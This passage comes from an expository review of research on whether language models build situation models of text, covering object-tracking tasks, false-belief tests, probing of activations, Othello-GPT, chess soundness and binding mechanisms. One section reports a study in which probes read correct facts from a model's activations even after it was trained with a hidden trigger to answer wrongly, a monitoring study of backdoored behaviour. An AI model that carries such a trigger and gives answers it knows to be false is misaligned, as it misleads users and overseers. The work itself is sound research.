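Kim and colleagues then compared pairs of models that differed only in further training on code. The extra code clearly helped the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. It also helped a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which was trained on four times as much extra code, but made little difference to the smallest Llama 2 and to Gemma. Further training on mathematics had no consistent benefit. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter Code Llama also tuned to follow instructions, got 64.9% of the changed boxes right.

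For a time, these results suggested that a model had to be large and trained on a lot of code to track a scene. T5, a small model trained on text, was already an exception in 2023, when it became almost perfect at the boxes task after being trained on it. Later work with ordinary stories has undermined the conclusion.

### Stories that people can follow

Kim and Schuster did not formally test people, and they would not have expected anyone to remember the contents of seven boxes without looking back. Drożdż and Heilbron wrote short stories in which a character tidies her room, and gave them to both people and models. The stories have five levels of complexity. At the first level, the character puts one object in one place, and at the second, she then moves it. The third level has two objects and three places, the fourth has three objects whose movements interleave, and the fifth has four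 objects and four places. In one fourth-level story, Emma puts a photo in the basket, moves a pen from the box to the drawer, finds a watch in the drawer and puts it in the basket too.

The researchers asked both explicitly and implicitly where an object was. The explicit question required people and models to name the place. For the implicit question, people chose between two answers, while the researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to two continuations. In one continuation, the character later picks the object up from the right place, and in the other, from a wrong one.

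The 48 participants had up to 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. Drożdż and Heilbron excluded anyone who got fewer than half the answers right on a task, which left 41 people for the explicit task and 43 for the implicit one. People did only the first four levels, because a pilot had shown that the fourth was already demanding.

People's accuracy fell from 87.2% at the first level to 65.0% at the fourth on the explicit questions, and from 89.0% to 76.0% on the implicit ones. Each additional level multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 0.68, so three more levels would reduce odds of nearly 7 to 1 to about 2 to 1. The object's position in the story had no significant effect, so longer stories seem to have been harder because people had more things to keep track of, not because the object came up earlier.

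Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, two models from 2024 with 70 and 72 billion parameters, stayed near 100% at every level. In the much smaller Pythia models, implicit accuracy rose steadily from 53.5% at 70 million parameters, barely above chance, to 89.6% at 12 billion, reaching the human level at only 410 million. The OLMo 2 models started higher, and complexity hurt the larger ones less. The smallest lost 18 percentage points between the easiest and hardest stories, while the 13-billion-parameter model lost 7. But the 32-billion-parameter base model did worse than the 13-billion one, which Drożdż and Heilbron tentatively attribute to changes in how its developers trained it.

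Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, raised the accuracy of explicit answers by up to 52.4 percentage points. It did not improve implicit accuracy, which fell from 88.5% to 78.0% in the smallest OLMo 2. Drożdż and Heilbron conclude that tuning helps a model express what it has tracked but does not improve its tracking. A base model's failure to answer a direct question is therefore weak evidence that it has lost track of the scene.

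The researchers also tested whether the models relied on where things usually are by replacing the ordinary objects with invented words such as "gallel", or with improbable things such as a volcano or justice. The change affected the models' predictions, and they assigned the stories with invented words a probability at least 10¹⁷ times lower. But accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the original, which is good evidence that the models used the particular story and not just general knowledge about tidying a room.

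### Why the stories are easier than the boxes

Drożdż and Heilbron argue that the boxes task resembles running a program more than reading. People would need to reason step by step to do it, probably with pen and paper. The boxes task also has more objects and changes than the implicit story task, and a model has to list every object in a box to get a point. In the implicit story task, a model that guesses will be right half the time.

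The direction of the question probably also matters. In the boxes task, the question is what a place contains, so a model has to find every object that entered the box and leave out those that were removed. In the stories, the question is where an object is. In all the sample stories that Drożdż and Heilbron print, the answer is the last place the text puts that object. A model could find that place without representing anything else in the room, and this method would work equally well for a gallel or a volcano.

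The rule would place Ana's key in her pocket but miss that the key is also in the garden. Stories like this would show whether a model can infer a location that no sentence states. Asking both "Where is the watch?" and "What is in the basket?" about the same story would also help, since a single representation of the room should supply both answers.

The results show that a model can track objects well in short stories without billions of parameters or specialised training on code. They don't establish whether a model could learn to do this without any code, because the training data for both Pythia and OLMo 2 included some.

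It is less clear that the models understood the stories better than people did, because people apparently had to answer from memory. But the exclusions raised the human average, so the gap between the larger models and unselected readers may be wider than the scores show.

### What a character knows

A situation model of a story may also need to include what the characters believe. Psychologists often test this with a false-belief task, in which someone moves an object while its owner is away. In Wimmer and Perner's 1983 version, a boy's mother moves his chocolate to another cupboard. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) reports that none of the children aged three to four pointed to the cupboard where the boy would look, while 86% of those aged six to nine did.

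Recent studies of language models use twelve such scenarios that Sean Trott and others published in 2023. In one of them, David stores some wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is away, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. The story ends with David going to get the wine from somewhere, and a model should give "garage" a higher probability than "fridge". In the true-belief version, David watches Marta move the wine, so the right answer is "fridge". Each scenario has 16 versions, which also vary the order in which the story mentions the two places, so a model can't succeed by always choosing the place mentioned last.

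*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models on these stories. Only 14 responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. The best model reached 74.5% accuracy and the average was 56.4%, compared with 82.7% for people. Accuracy was about 8 percentage points higher with each tenfold increase in parameters. Similar tests could have been in the models' training data, but Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the training data of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 and did not find these stories.

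The wording of the last sentence had a large effect. Models were more likely to choose the old location after "David thinks the wine is in the" than after "David goes to get the wine from the". Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 models and found that "thinks" improved accuracy when the character's belief was false and reduced it when the belief was true. Larger models did better on false beliefs but worse on true ones, so a test that used only false beliefs would have shown only the improvement.

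People often use "thinks" when they doubt or reject what someone believes. "David thinks the wine is in the fridge" suggests that it may be somewhere else. A model that has learned this association might choose the location Marta moved the wine from, even when David saw her move it. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also isolated a direction in the activations linked to "think", which they identify as the cause of the behaviour.

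People show the same bias, however. Trott and colleagues reanalyzed the answers of 613 people who had each read one story, and found that "thinks" shifted those answers towards the old location by about as much as it shifted the average model's. Sensitivity to this word therefore doesn't show that models lack something readers have. The clearer difference is that people's answers depended much more than any model's on what the character had seen.

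### One reader, several questions about the same scene

If a model represents the scene with David and Marta, it should be able to answer other questions about it. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott combined the false-belief questions with factual ones about where the object started, where it ended up, who put it in its original location and who moved it. They tested OLMo 2 and Pythia models at many points during training to see which abilities appeared first.

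The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 learned to say where the object was before it learned to answer the false-belief questions, and it generally remained better at locating the object. One would expect this order if a model needs the facts of a scene before it can work out who knows them. The Pythia models never got above chance on the belief questions, whatever their size, although Drożdż and Heilbron found that the larger ones could follow objects around a room. The Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens of text, compared with about 5 trillion for this OLMo 2 model. Following an object apparently takes much less training than following a belief about it, although the two studies used different stories.

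Late in the first stage of its training, OLMo 2 suddenly got better at predicting where David would go to get the wine when he didn't know it had been moved from the garage. At about the same time, it got much worse at completing "David thinks" when he had seen the move. In both cases, the model chose the garage more often, so part of the gain on false beliefs may reflect a growing tendency to name the old location rather than a better grasp of what David knows.

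The researchers then asked the same questions about Marta. She moved the wine, so she knows where it is whether or not David was watching. Yet when the last sentence began "Marta thinks", the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 gave the old location the higher probability. It also leaned towards the old location when David had been away. David's ignorance affected the answer about Marta, as though the model represented that someone was mistaken but did not link the mistake to the right person.

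This is a failure of binding, the step that links a property to the character who has it. The study did not test people on the question about Marta, so it doesn't show whether hurried readers ever make the same mistake. Still, Marta's knowledge follows from the story's central event, and a reader who understood that event should not need to work out anything else.

The model also usually chose Marta when asked who had put the wine in the garage, though David had. It correctly said that she moved the wine to the fridge, but a model that always answered "Marta" would have got that question right too. Its answers about location are more impressive, because always naming the same place would have been wrong about either the start or the end of the story. Rewording the questions so that they differed only in the location did not remove the bias towards Marta.

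Post-training improved the model's answers about where David would go if he didn't know the wine had been moved, but it did not remove the effect of the word "thinks". The paper describes the model's picture of the situation as partly coherent. The picture includes the wine's movement and some of its consequences for David, but does not reliably distinguish the two characters' roles.

### Small words that change the scene

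Verb forms can also determine what is true in a story. If Lena ran down the stairs, she is downstairs, but if she was running down them, she may not have arrived. In *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) put sentences like these into 16 stories and asked seven models to judge statements about the result. They used 30 versions of each prompt so that the findings would not depend on one wording. The human figures come from an earlier study with the same kind of material.

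| What the story states | Statement to judge | Expected answer | Models correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena ran down the stairs | Lena is downstairs | true | 88% | 88% |
| Lena ran down the stairs | Lena is not downstairs | false | 89% | 93% |
| Lena was running down the stairs | Lena is downstairs | false | 35% | 61% |
| Lena was running down the stairs | Lena is not downstairs | true | 18% | 71% |

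The models mostly treated the unfinished action as finished. De Langis and colleagues suggest that the models relied on the more common pattern, in which stories report completed events. The expected answers for the unfinished action are debatable, since Lena may well have reached the bottom by the end of the story. Many people did not give the expected answers either. But accuracy remained low when the researchers removed the rest of the story, so the later events cannot explain the whole difference.

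The same study tested whether verb form affected how models explained an event. In one story, Rob either washed or was washing the dishes, Alisha arranged some flowers, and several sentences later there was a loud noise. People more often attribute the noise to the dishes if Rob was still washing them. The models showed the same tendency, but most attributed it to the dishes much less often than people did. Larger models came closer to human answers on this question, but not on whether Lena had arrived.

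Sometimes a reader has to decide whether a thing exists in the scene. After "The farmer owned a cow", a writer can continue with "It was away on the meadow." After "The farmer didn't own a cow", the same continuation makes no sense, because there is no cow for "it" to refer to. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions*, tested six models and 104 people on such pairs, and 85 of the people passed the attention checks. All six models gave the continuation a higher probability when the farmer owned a cow.

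The result reversed when Zhu and colleagues began the continuation with "In fact". All the models now gave it a higher probability after the sentence in which the farmer had no cow, while people's preferences hardly changed. The researchers suggest that "in fact" often occurs with negation in the models' training text. The phrase also sounds a little odd after a plain statement that the farmer owned a cow, so the lower probability there may partly reflect the awkward wording. A comparison of probabilities can therefore measure how well the words go together when the researcher meant to test whether the model represents the cow as existing.

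These experiments show that one word can change a model's answer, but their percentages are poor estimates of how often current models would make the same mistakes. The aspect study used models from 2024, and the largest open model in the pronoun study had 8 billion parameters. Companies now offer far stronger models. The methods will stay useful longer because they identify which changes to a question should not affect the answer.

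### What an answer reveals about the process behind it

A correct answer rules out only shortcuts that would have given a wrong answer. Tang and colleagues put objects with the same name in two boxes and found that removing one often made Code Llama omit the other as well. The original boxes task could not have revealed this mistake, because each kind of object appears in only one box. Drożdż and Heilbron used invented words, so a model could not guess from typical locations, but it could still answer with the last place the text gives.

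A correct answer also does not show whether the model tracked the scene as it read the text or reconstructed it only when needed. The implicit task does not settle this either, because a continuation about picking up the watch also makes the watch's location relevant.

Accuracy on separate questions can also overstate how well a model represents a whole scene. If a model gets each of seven boxes right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all seven right in only about 48% of scenes (0.9⁷). The figure will be higher if its errors tend to occur together, so researchers would have to score all the answers about each scene jointly to measure it.

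A model's pattern of errors can be more informative than its score. If a model uses a single picture of the scene, even a wrong one, its mistakes should be consistent with each other. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 made inconsistent mistakes. It named Marta as the person who moved the wine to the fridge, yet gave "garage" a higher probability than "fridge" after "Marta thinks the wine is in the".

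## Can the state of a described world be read from a model's activations, and does the model use it?

Correct answers don't show how a model arrived at them, so researchers also look for the state of the described world in its activations. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) was an early paper that claimed to have found it. The researchers studied two small language models, BART and T5, using texts about two simple worlds. In Alchemy, a text lists the coloured liquids in seven beakers and then gives instructions for draining, pouring and mixing them. In TextWorld, a program generates text adventures in which a player walks through rooms, opens doors and picks things up. The researchers trained the models to continue such texts, froze their weights and then trained linear probes to read the state of the world after the latest event from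 the models' activations.

Suppose the probe has to say what the third beaker now holds. The researchers averaged the activations at the words that first described that beaker, such as "the third beaker has 3 red", to get a vector z. They also ran the model on a sentence for each possible answer, such as "the third beaker has 1 green", which gave a vector e for each amount v and colour c. The probe chose the answer with the highest value of

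e(v, c) · (Wz + b),

where the training of the probe sets the numbers in W and b.

The encoder in BART and T5 lets each token attend to the whole text, so an instruction to drain the third beaker can change the activations at the words that first described it. Those activations can therefore carry information about the beaker's final contents. This could not work in the transformers behind chatbots, where the activations at a word do not depend on anything that comes later.

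The probes correctly identified the contents of 75.0% of the beakers with BART and 75.5% with T5. They got all seven beakers right in only 7.6% of cases with BART and 14.3% with T5. In TextWorld, the probes labelled facts as true, false or unknown, and recovered the complete state 48.7% of the time with BART and 53.8% with T5.

Li, Nye and Andreas also tested whether T5 and BART used the information about the described world in their activations. They took two texts that began with the same beakers. The first text ended by draining the first beaker, and the second text ended by draining the second. They then copied the activations for the second beaker's description from the second text into the first. Neither text drained both beakers, but if the activations represented the beakers' states, the mixed activations should represent both as empty, and the model should write instructions that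 draw on neither. T5 did so in 75.4% of its continuations, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% from the unmixed activations. BART did so in 57.7%, compared with 20.4% and 16.1%.

### How much of the accuracy came from easy cases

Most Alchemy questions are easy because the beaker either ended in its initial state or had been emptied by an instruction. Kim and Schuster found that the probe was correct on 86.8% of these questions and only 3.1% of the others. Drożdż and Heilbron accept this objection.

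The errors that Li, Nye and Andreas report for BART also support it. Of the probe's wrong predictions, 36.8% were that the beaker still held its original contents and 63.2% were that it was empty. Its predictions therefore seem to have been mostly limited to "unchanged" and "empty". Its error rate also rose from 11.3% after one instruction to 33.4% after four.

Kim and Schuster raised similar problems with the other experiments. Some facts in TextWorld never vary (the chest of drawers is always in the bedroom), and always giving the most common answer from the training data achieves 88.5% accuracy, compared with 96.9% for the probe. The intervention always used activations from a text in which a beaker was drained. The result may show only that the word "drain" affected the activations for the beaker's description, so Kim and Schuster would want the experiment repeated with changes that can't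 be identified from a single word.

Because of this objection, the experiments don't show that models combine a series of events, but they are still good evidence that a model can link a simple change to the correct beaker. BART's probe was right about 55.4% of the beakers that had changed. If it failed on nearly all the complicated changes, it must have recognised roughly four in five of the emptied beakers, which required the model to link the draining to the correct one. Probes applied to another beaker's description did barely better than always guessing the most common state.

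The score of 3.1% does not prove that the models could not follow complicated changes, either. Kim and Schuster note that Alchemy also requires arithmetic and knowledge of how colours mix, such as that red and green liquid together make brown. A model could have followed every pour and still got the colour wrong.

### What a probe can find that the model did not work out

A probe learns from labelled examples, so some of its success may come from the probe itself or from the text. One check is to train the probe on a network with random weights. For Alchemy, the best such probe still got 64.9% of the beakers right. A network with random weights still preserves information about the words, so a probe can recover each beaker's original contents and will be right whenever those contents haven't changed. The language model's training therefore accounts for about ten of the 75 percentage points.

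Other controls test whether information about an object is found mainly at the words that mention it. In TextWorld, Li, Nye and Andreas tried to read facts about one object from mentions of another, for example whether the chest was open from the words "old key". Accuracy fell by only one to three percentage points. The model may spread information about the room across many words, or the probe may have learned which facts are usually true in these games.

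When a probe has more capacity, it is harder to tell whether the model or the probe worked out the state. A trained transformer decoder recovered the complete Alchemy state from BART's activations in 53.5% of cases, compared with 7.55% for a linear probe. BART may represent the state in a form that a linear probe cannot read. But a decoder with several layers might also extract the original contents and the instructions from the activations and work out the result itself. The decoder recovered nothing from a network with random weights, which shows that it needed BART's training, but not that BART had already tracked the state.

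Even a linear probe may detect a by-product that the network never uses, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg warn that this risk grows with the number of activations the probe can read. The network may not have learned the information either, since a linear probe can also roughly recover facts about geography and society from simple counts of which words occur together.

Their condition for a causal world model can be written as an equation. Let z be the activations at some layer, g the probe and f₂ the rest of the network. Let h pick out one aspect of the output, such as whether a continuation uses the second beaker. The condition holds if there is a function φ₂ such that

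h(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z)).

Knowing the decoded state is enough to predict the corresponding aspect of the output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg illustrate this with a network that learned to write product reviews one character at a time. One neuron's value tracked the reviewer's mood. Fixing it at 0 produced negative reviews, and fixing it at 1 produced positive ones. The neuron did not determine each character, so the world model was causal but incomplete.

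They classify the representation found in the Alchemy and TextWorld experiments as a local world model, because nobody had shown that it also explained what the models did with other kinds of text. They suspect local models are the most researchers can hope to find in a general-purpose system.

### Facts as bound propositions

The Alchemy probe needed a list of possible answers for each beaker. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built propositions from smaller parts instead. Their texts describe two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food. From "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist," the method should recover WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). They applied it to Tulu 2, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters.

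Four linear probes first look for names, countries, occupations and foods at each token. They would find Greg, Laura, nurse and physicist, but not who does which job. For that, Feng and colleagues relied on an earlier discovery that activations contain something like matching tags:

- Z(Greg) = f(Greg) + b₀ and Z(nurse) = f(nurse) + b′₀
- Z(Laura) = f(Laura) + b₁ and Z(physicist) = f(physicist) + b′₁

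Here Z is the activation at a word, and f is the part that carries the word's meaning. The vectors b₀ and b′₀ are the tags that bind Greg to his job, and b₁ and b′₁ bind Laura to hers.

To find where the model keeps the tags, the researchers moved both people's tags to their midpoint, so the model could no longer match people to attributes. They then measured which small changes to the activations for a name and an attribute together restored the correct answer. Swapping two people's activations in just 50 of the 5,120 dimensions, identified this way, swapped the model's answers about where they lived. The swap also worked in texts about three people, although the researchers had found the dimensions using texts about two. The tags therefore pass the causal test. To decode a whole text, the method matches each country, occupation and food to the name with the most similar tag.

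Feng and colleagues trained the probes only on short template sentences. The probes recovered all six facts 97% of the time on new templates, 55% on stories that GPT-3.5 had written from the same facts, and 26% on Spanish translations. Most errors were small. The overlap between the decoded facts and the true ones (the number of facts in both sets divided by the number in either) averaged 0.90 for the stories and 0.78 for the Spanish. Asking the model about each fact gave an overlap of 0.98 for the stories and 0.78 for the Spanish.

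The probes were more useful when the model gave wrong answers. Feng and colleagues tried three ways of producing them:

- **A misleading instruction.** They put "Always answer the opposite" before the text. On the templates, the model's answers gave all six facts correctly only 7% of the time, while the probes still recovered them 98% of the time.
- **A hidden trigger.** They trained the model to answer questions about Spanish texts incorrectly. The overlap between its answers and the facts fell to 0, but that of the decoded facts fell only from 0.78 to 0.68.
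- **A stereotype.** The text made clear whether each of two people was male or female, sometimes against the stereotype for their occupation. The tags matched the text more often than the model's answers did.

A model has to represent the right answer in order to give its opposite, so the first case is less surprising than it looks. These results show that a model can represent the text correctly and still give a wrong answer. That is not always what happens, however. In the third case the tags were biased too, which suggests that stereotypes affected both how the model represented the two people and how it answered. Li, Nye and Andreas had left open whether a model's mistakes come from errors in the state it represents, and some of the mistakes in this case apparently did.

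Most of these facts belong to the textbase, since the text states them. The test of stereotypes goes further. In one example, the nurse lives in Singapore, the chief executive lives in Canada, and the person who lives in Canada is female, so the model has to combine two sentences to bind "female" to the chief executive. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports success on the same kind of example with a different subspace, organised by an entity index and a relation index. The subspace kept its structure when the researchers changed the surface content of the text.

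The situations described in Feng and colleagues' texts don't change, however, so their results provide little evidence about whether a model updates its representation of a situation. Tang and colleagues probed a 70-billion-parameter Llama for the contents of boxes after several moves and found no complete representation of them at the last token.

The method can also find only what researchers have decided to look for. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that it is far from being able to reveal propositions they did not anticipate. A probe for countries and occupations would not detect that a model represents Greg and Laura as married.

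### Following a clue through a sentence

*Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues, 2023) traces how one word changes the interpretation of another, rather than decoding a state. If Paul tried to call George but "he wasn't successful", "he" refers to Paul. Changing "successful" to "available" makes "he" refer to George. Grammar allows both readings, so the reader has to know what happens when one person calls another.

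Yamakoshi and colleagues replaced the pronoun with a blank and compared the probabilities that ALBERT gave to the two names. Like the encoders of BART and T5, ALBERT can attend to the whole sentence. It preferred the right name in both versions of the sentence for only 31.5% of the 200 pairs, compared with 94.1% for people. The researchers then concentrated on pairs that ALBERT got right, patching in activations from the other version of the sentence, one layer and one word at a time, and measuring how far the preference shifted.

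In the early layers, replacing the activation at "successful" or "available" switched the model's choice. From about the ninth layer this effect weakened, and replacing the activations at the two names began to affect the choice. In one example, effects appeared earlier at "tried to call" and at the comma. Information from the clue word therefore seems to pass through the description of the event before reaching the pronoun.

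Two controls help rule out other explanations. Swapping words with the same meaning, such as "available" and "accessible", had no significant effect. When the researchers made one of the names plural, so that "wasn't" or "weren't" determined the answer, information moved more directly from the verb to the blank. This suggests that ALBERT used a different process when it needed knowledge of the situation.

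The swaps are better evidence of where the information went than of what it was. Being called and being available generally go together, so ALBERT could have used a schema of phone calls. It did apply the schema to the right person in a particular sentence, which a situation model must also do. However, no one decoded a representation of Paul's failed call. Yamakoshi and colleagues cautiously claim that a model that passes such a test behaves as if it had a situation model.

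### Board games with a known state

A list of moves in a board game determines the position exactly, whereas stories leave room for argument about what is true in them. In 2022, Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of legal moves in Othello, a game in which a player places a disc on an 8-by-8 board and turns over any of the opponent's discs trapped in a line. The model received only the names of squares, without the rules or any indication that there was a board, but it learned to choose legal moves almost every time.

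Linear probes misclassified about a fifth of the squares. Probes with one hidden layer misclassified under 2%, compared with about a quarter when the network had random weights. The researchers then edited the activations until the probe classified a chosen square as holding a disc of the other colour, and the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the edited board. This worked even for positions that could never arise in a real game.

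In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found why the linear probes had failed. The probes were trained to label discs black or white, but Othello-GPT represents a disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. "Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, so no weighted sum can turn it into "black" on both. When they changed the labels to "mine" and "yours", linear probes became highly accurate. The researchers could also change the network's moves by adding a single direction to its activations. A probe can therefore fail because its labels don't match how the network represents the state.

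Othello-GPT satisfies the definition of a causal world model much better than BART or T5 did. Its output is a list of legal moves, not a copy of the board, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg would also call the world model emergent. But they add that the network still uses a variety of brittle heuristics. Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game it often computed legal moves before it had finished computing the board state, so a model can use an accurate state for some predictions and shortcuts for others.

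### Good predictions from a wrong map

Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) tested what a network's predictions imply, without assuming that the network stores a state in any particular form. A network that represents a city should allow the same onward journeys after any two routes that end at the same junction, and it should distinguish between routes that end at different junctions.

Researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The transformers almost always chose possible turns and found valid routes between new pairs of places. A probe could usually identify the current junction. But the transformers often treated two routes to the same place as if they ended in different places. When the researchers reconstructed the map that the predictions implied, it had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets.

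Because of its wrong map, a network trained on shortest routes handled detours badly. It completed nearly all of its journeys without detours, but only about two-thirds when the researchers forced a random but legal detour at 1% of the turns. A network trained on random drives did much better. Part of the problem was the training data, since shortest routes contain little information about streets that a sensible driver would avoid.

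In 2025, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, which it did with great accuracy. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on a planet. If the network had represented the masses and distances, its predicted forces should have followed Newton's law. Instead, they fitted a nonsensical formula that changed with the sample of solar systems.

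This result shows that a model can predict well without the representation a physicist would choose. The transformer may still have had a useful representation of the orbits. Kepler described the planets' paths accurately without a law of force, and a network could do something similar. A model might also represent enough of Ana's story to write the next scene but lack other facts that follow from the story.

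The two approaches also define a world model differently. Vafa and colleagues judge a network by whether its predictions fit a single correct world. A network that makes inconsistent predictions can still meet the definition of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg if it has a map that it partly uses. Both criteria matter for stories, because a probe may show that the model represents Ana's key as being in the garden, but a reader of the model's next chapter will care whether the key stays there.

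### Chess against an opponent looking for mistakes

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, test such consistency more strictly. They call a model sound if its chosen next move is legal after every valid sequence of moves. A single illegal reply proves that a model is not sound, so they built opponents that play only legal moves, chosen to provoke an illegal reply.

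Researchers trained 24 transformers, each with 86 million parameters, on chess games that were either random or played by people and chess programs. On ordinary test games, the models trained on the largest data sets chose legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. But opponents that tried to provoke illegal moves succeeded against all 24 models. The most effective opponent looked one move ahead and picked the move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. It provoked an illegal move in 97.2% of games against a model trained to predict the next token on 10 million random games.

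A model trained in the same way on 16 million human games failed much less often, in just under 40% of games against this opponent, when the games started from openings in its training data. When they started with 60 random legal moves instead, it failed in 86.4%. The model had apparently learned to stay within familiar kinds of game more than it had learned the rules.

Balogh and Jelasity also trained linear probes to read the board from the models' activations, then had the models play an opponent that chose moves to make the probe as wrong as possible. If the models used the decoded board to choose moves, this opponent should have caused many illegal moves. Against the model trained on human games, it caused one only about 6% of the time, less often than an opponent playing at random. When models trained on the largest data sets did make an illegal move against it, they usually chose a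 move that was also illegal on the board decoded from their activations.

Training the models to predict the board along with the next move hardly improved their soundness. The researchers conclude that the decoded boards have little or no causal effect on most of the models' predictions.

That conclusion may be too broad, because their probes read only the last layer. A model could use the board in its middle layers to choose a move and still carry an unused copy to the last layer, much as Huang and Chang's object-counting network did with its count. Edits to the middle layers, like those that changed Othello-GPT's moves, would show whether the chess models use the board there.

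## Does a model update its picture as it reads, or work it out when asked?

A probe can recover who lives where, but it doesn't show when the model linked the person to the place. The model could have linked them while processing the sentence, or only when a question named the person. To find out, researchers trace which activations a model uses at each point in the text. Most began with facts that never change, because a model has to link, for example, an apple to Box 1 before it can track the apple when it moves.

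### How a model links a name to a country

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) discovered the matching tags that the propositional probes later relied on, and called them binding IDs. They gave a 30-billion-parameter Llama model short texts saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. In their account, the model finds Bob's country by looking for the country whose tag matches his.

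If this is right, the answer should depend only on the country and its tag in the activations at "France". When Feng and Steinhardt replaced those activations with ones for the first country in another text, the model placed Alice in the new country and still placed Bob in Thailand. The answer also shouldn't depend on word order, and it hardly changed when they altered the model's position information so that Alice and Bob effectively swapped places.

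They also edited the tags. From 500 texts they estimated the average difference between the first and second tags, then used it to swap the tags of the two countries. The model's accuracy on the original facts fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the tags of the two names had the same effect, and swapping both pairs restored accuracy to at least 97%, because the two changes cancelled out. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

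The tags are fairly general. Tags from a task about coloured shapes worked 71% of the time in texts about three people and their countries, compared with 88% for the country task's own tags and 33% for chance. Every sufficiently large Llama and Pythia model that Feng and Steinhardt examined used such tags, but one model solved a question-answering task in another way.

A transformer computes its activations for "France" before it reaches the question, so it has already done some of the processing by then. Those activations include a tag that makes the answer easier to find but doesn't contain it.

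### From the box to the apple

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced the route to the answer in a 7-billion-parameter Llama. They used a version of the boxes task in which nothing moves. The text puts the apple in Box F and other objects in six other boxes, then ends with "Box F contains the". Four groups of attention heads produce the next word:

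1. At the first "F", heads collect information from the phrase that puts the apple there.
2. At the second "F", heads fetch that information from the first.
3. At the final "the", heads fetch it from the second "F".
4. Later heads at "the" use it to attend to the word "apple" and copy it.

The first three groups pass along the object's position in the list. The model retrieves the apple itself only in the last step, from the place where the text mentions it.

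The circuit has 72 heads. When the researchers replaced the output of every other head with its average, the model still got 66% of the questions right, the same as the complete model. Random sets of 72 heads got almost none right. Further training on arithmetic raised the complete model's accuracy to 82%, and the original 72 heads alone now reached 72 or 73%. The training seems mostly to have improved a procedure the model already had.

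### Looking back for a character's belief

The same kind of retrieval can answer questions about what characters believe. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) uses a story in which Bob fills one opaque container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The question is what Carla believes her container holds.

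The researchers call this procedure a lookback. The model copies a piece of reference information to two places. One copy, the address, sits beside the information to retrieve, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. Because the pointer matches the address, attention at that token can find the payload.

A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 answers the question about Carla with two lookbacks. It represents each character, container and drink by a number for its order of appearance, and its activations at "coffee" come to include the numbers for Carla, her container and the drink. In the first lookback, the model uses the numbers for Carla and her container to retrieve the drink's number. In the second, it uses the drink's number to retrieve the word "coffee".

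To check this, the researchers ran the model on a second story with new drinks, in which the answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. They copied the activations at the final token into the model's run on the original story, whose answer was "coffee". At layers 34 to 52, this changed the answer to "beer", the first drink in the original story. "Beer" was not the right answer to either question, so the copied activations must have carried something like "the first drink". After layer 56, the same copying produced "tea", because the model had by then retrieved the word.

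The model uses a third lookback if the text adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions. It marks the sentence that says so and later uses the mark to bring in information about Carla. The exact content of this information is uncertain because the stories have only two characters. The information appears at the tokens of the question and answer, which suggests that the model works out what Bob knows about Carla's drink only when asked.

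Prakash and colleagues offer a plausible reason for this arrangement. During training, a model has no access to the text that comes next, and it cannot work out answers in advance to every possible question about a story. But it can store the facts in a form that makes them easy to find.

### What happens in a longer list

Order numbers work well for two or three items but poorly in the middle of a long list. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that models supplement them with two other signals. In one of their examples, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In a second text, Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is about her. The researchers copied the activations at the final token from the second text into the first, just before the model retrieved its answer. The result depends on what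 those activations carry:

- The answer is "jam" if they carry a position, because Joe and his jam come second in the first text.
- The answer is "ale" if they carry the name Ann, because Ann loves ale in the first text.
- The answer is "pie" if they carry a pointer to the word "pie" itself.

In lists of 20 groups, each with three linked items, position largely determined the answer at either end but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. There it often led to a neighbouring group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three signals in a formula for the score of the candidate answer in group i:

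Yᵢ = w₁ N(i; p, σ²) + w₂ [i = l] + w₃ [i = r].

Here p, l and r are the groups that the position, the name and the pointer pick out. N is a bell curve centred on p that widens when p is in the middle of the list, and each square bracket equals 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise. The formula's predictions scored 0.95 for similarity to those of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, where 1 means identical. Position alone scored 0.44, worse than giving every candidate the same probability.

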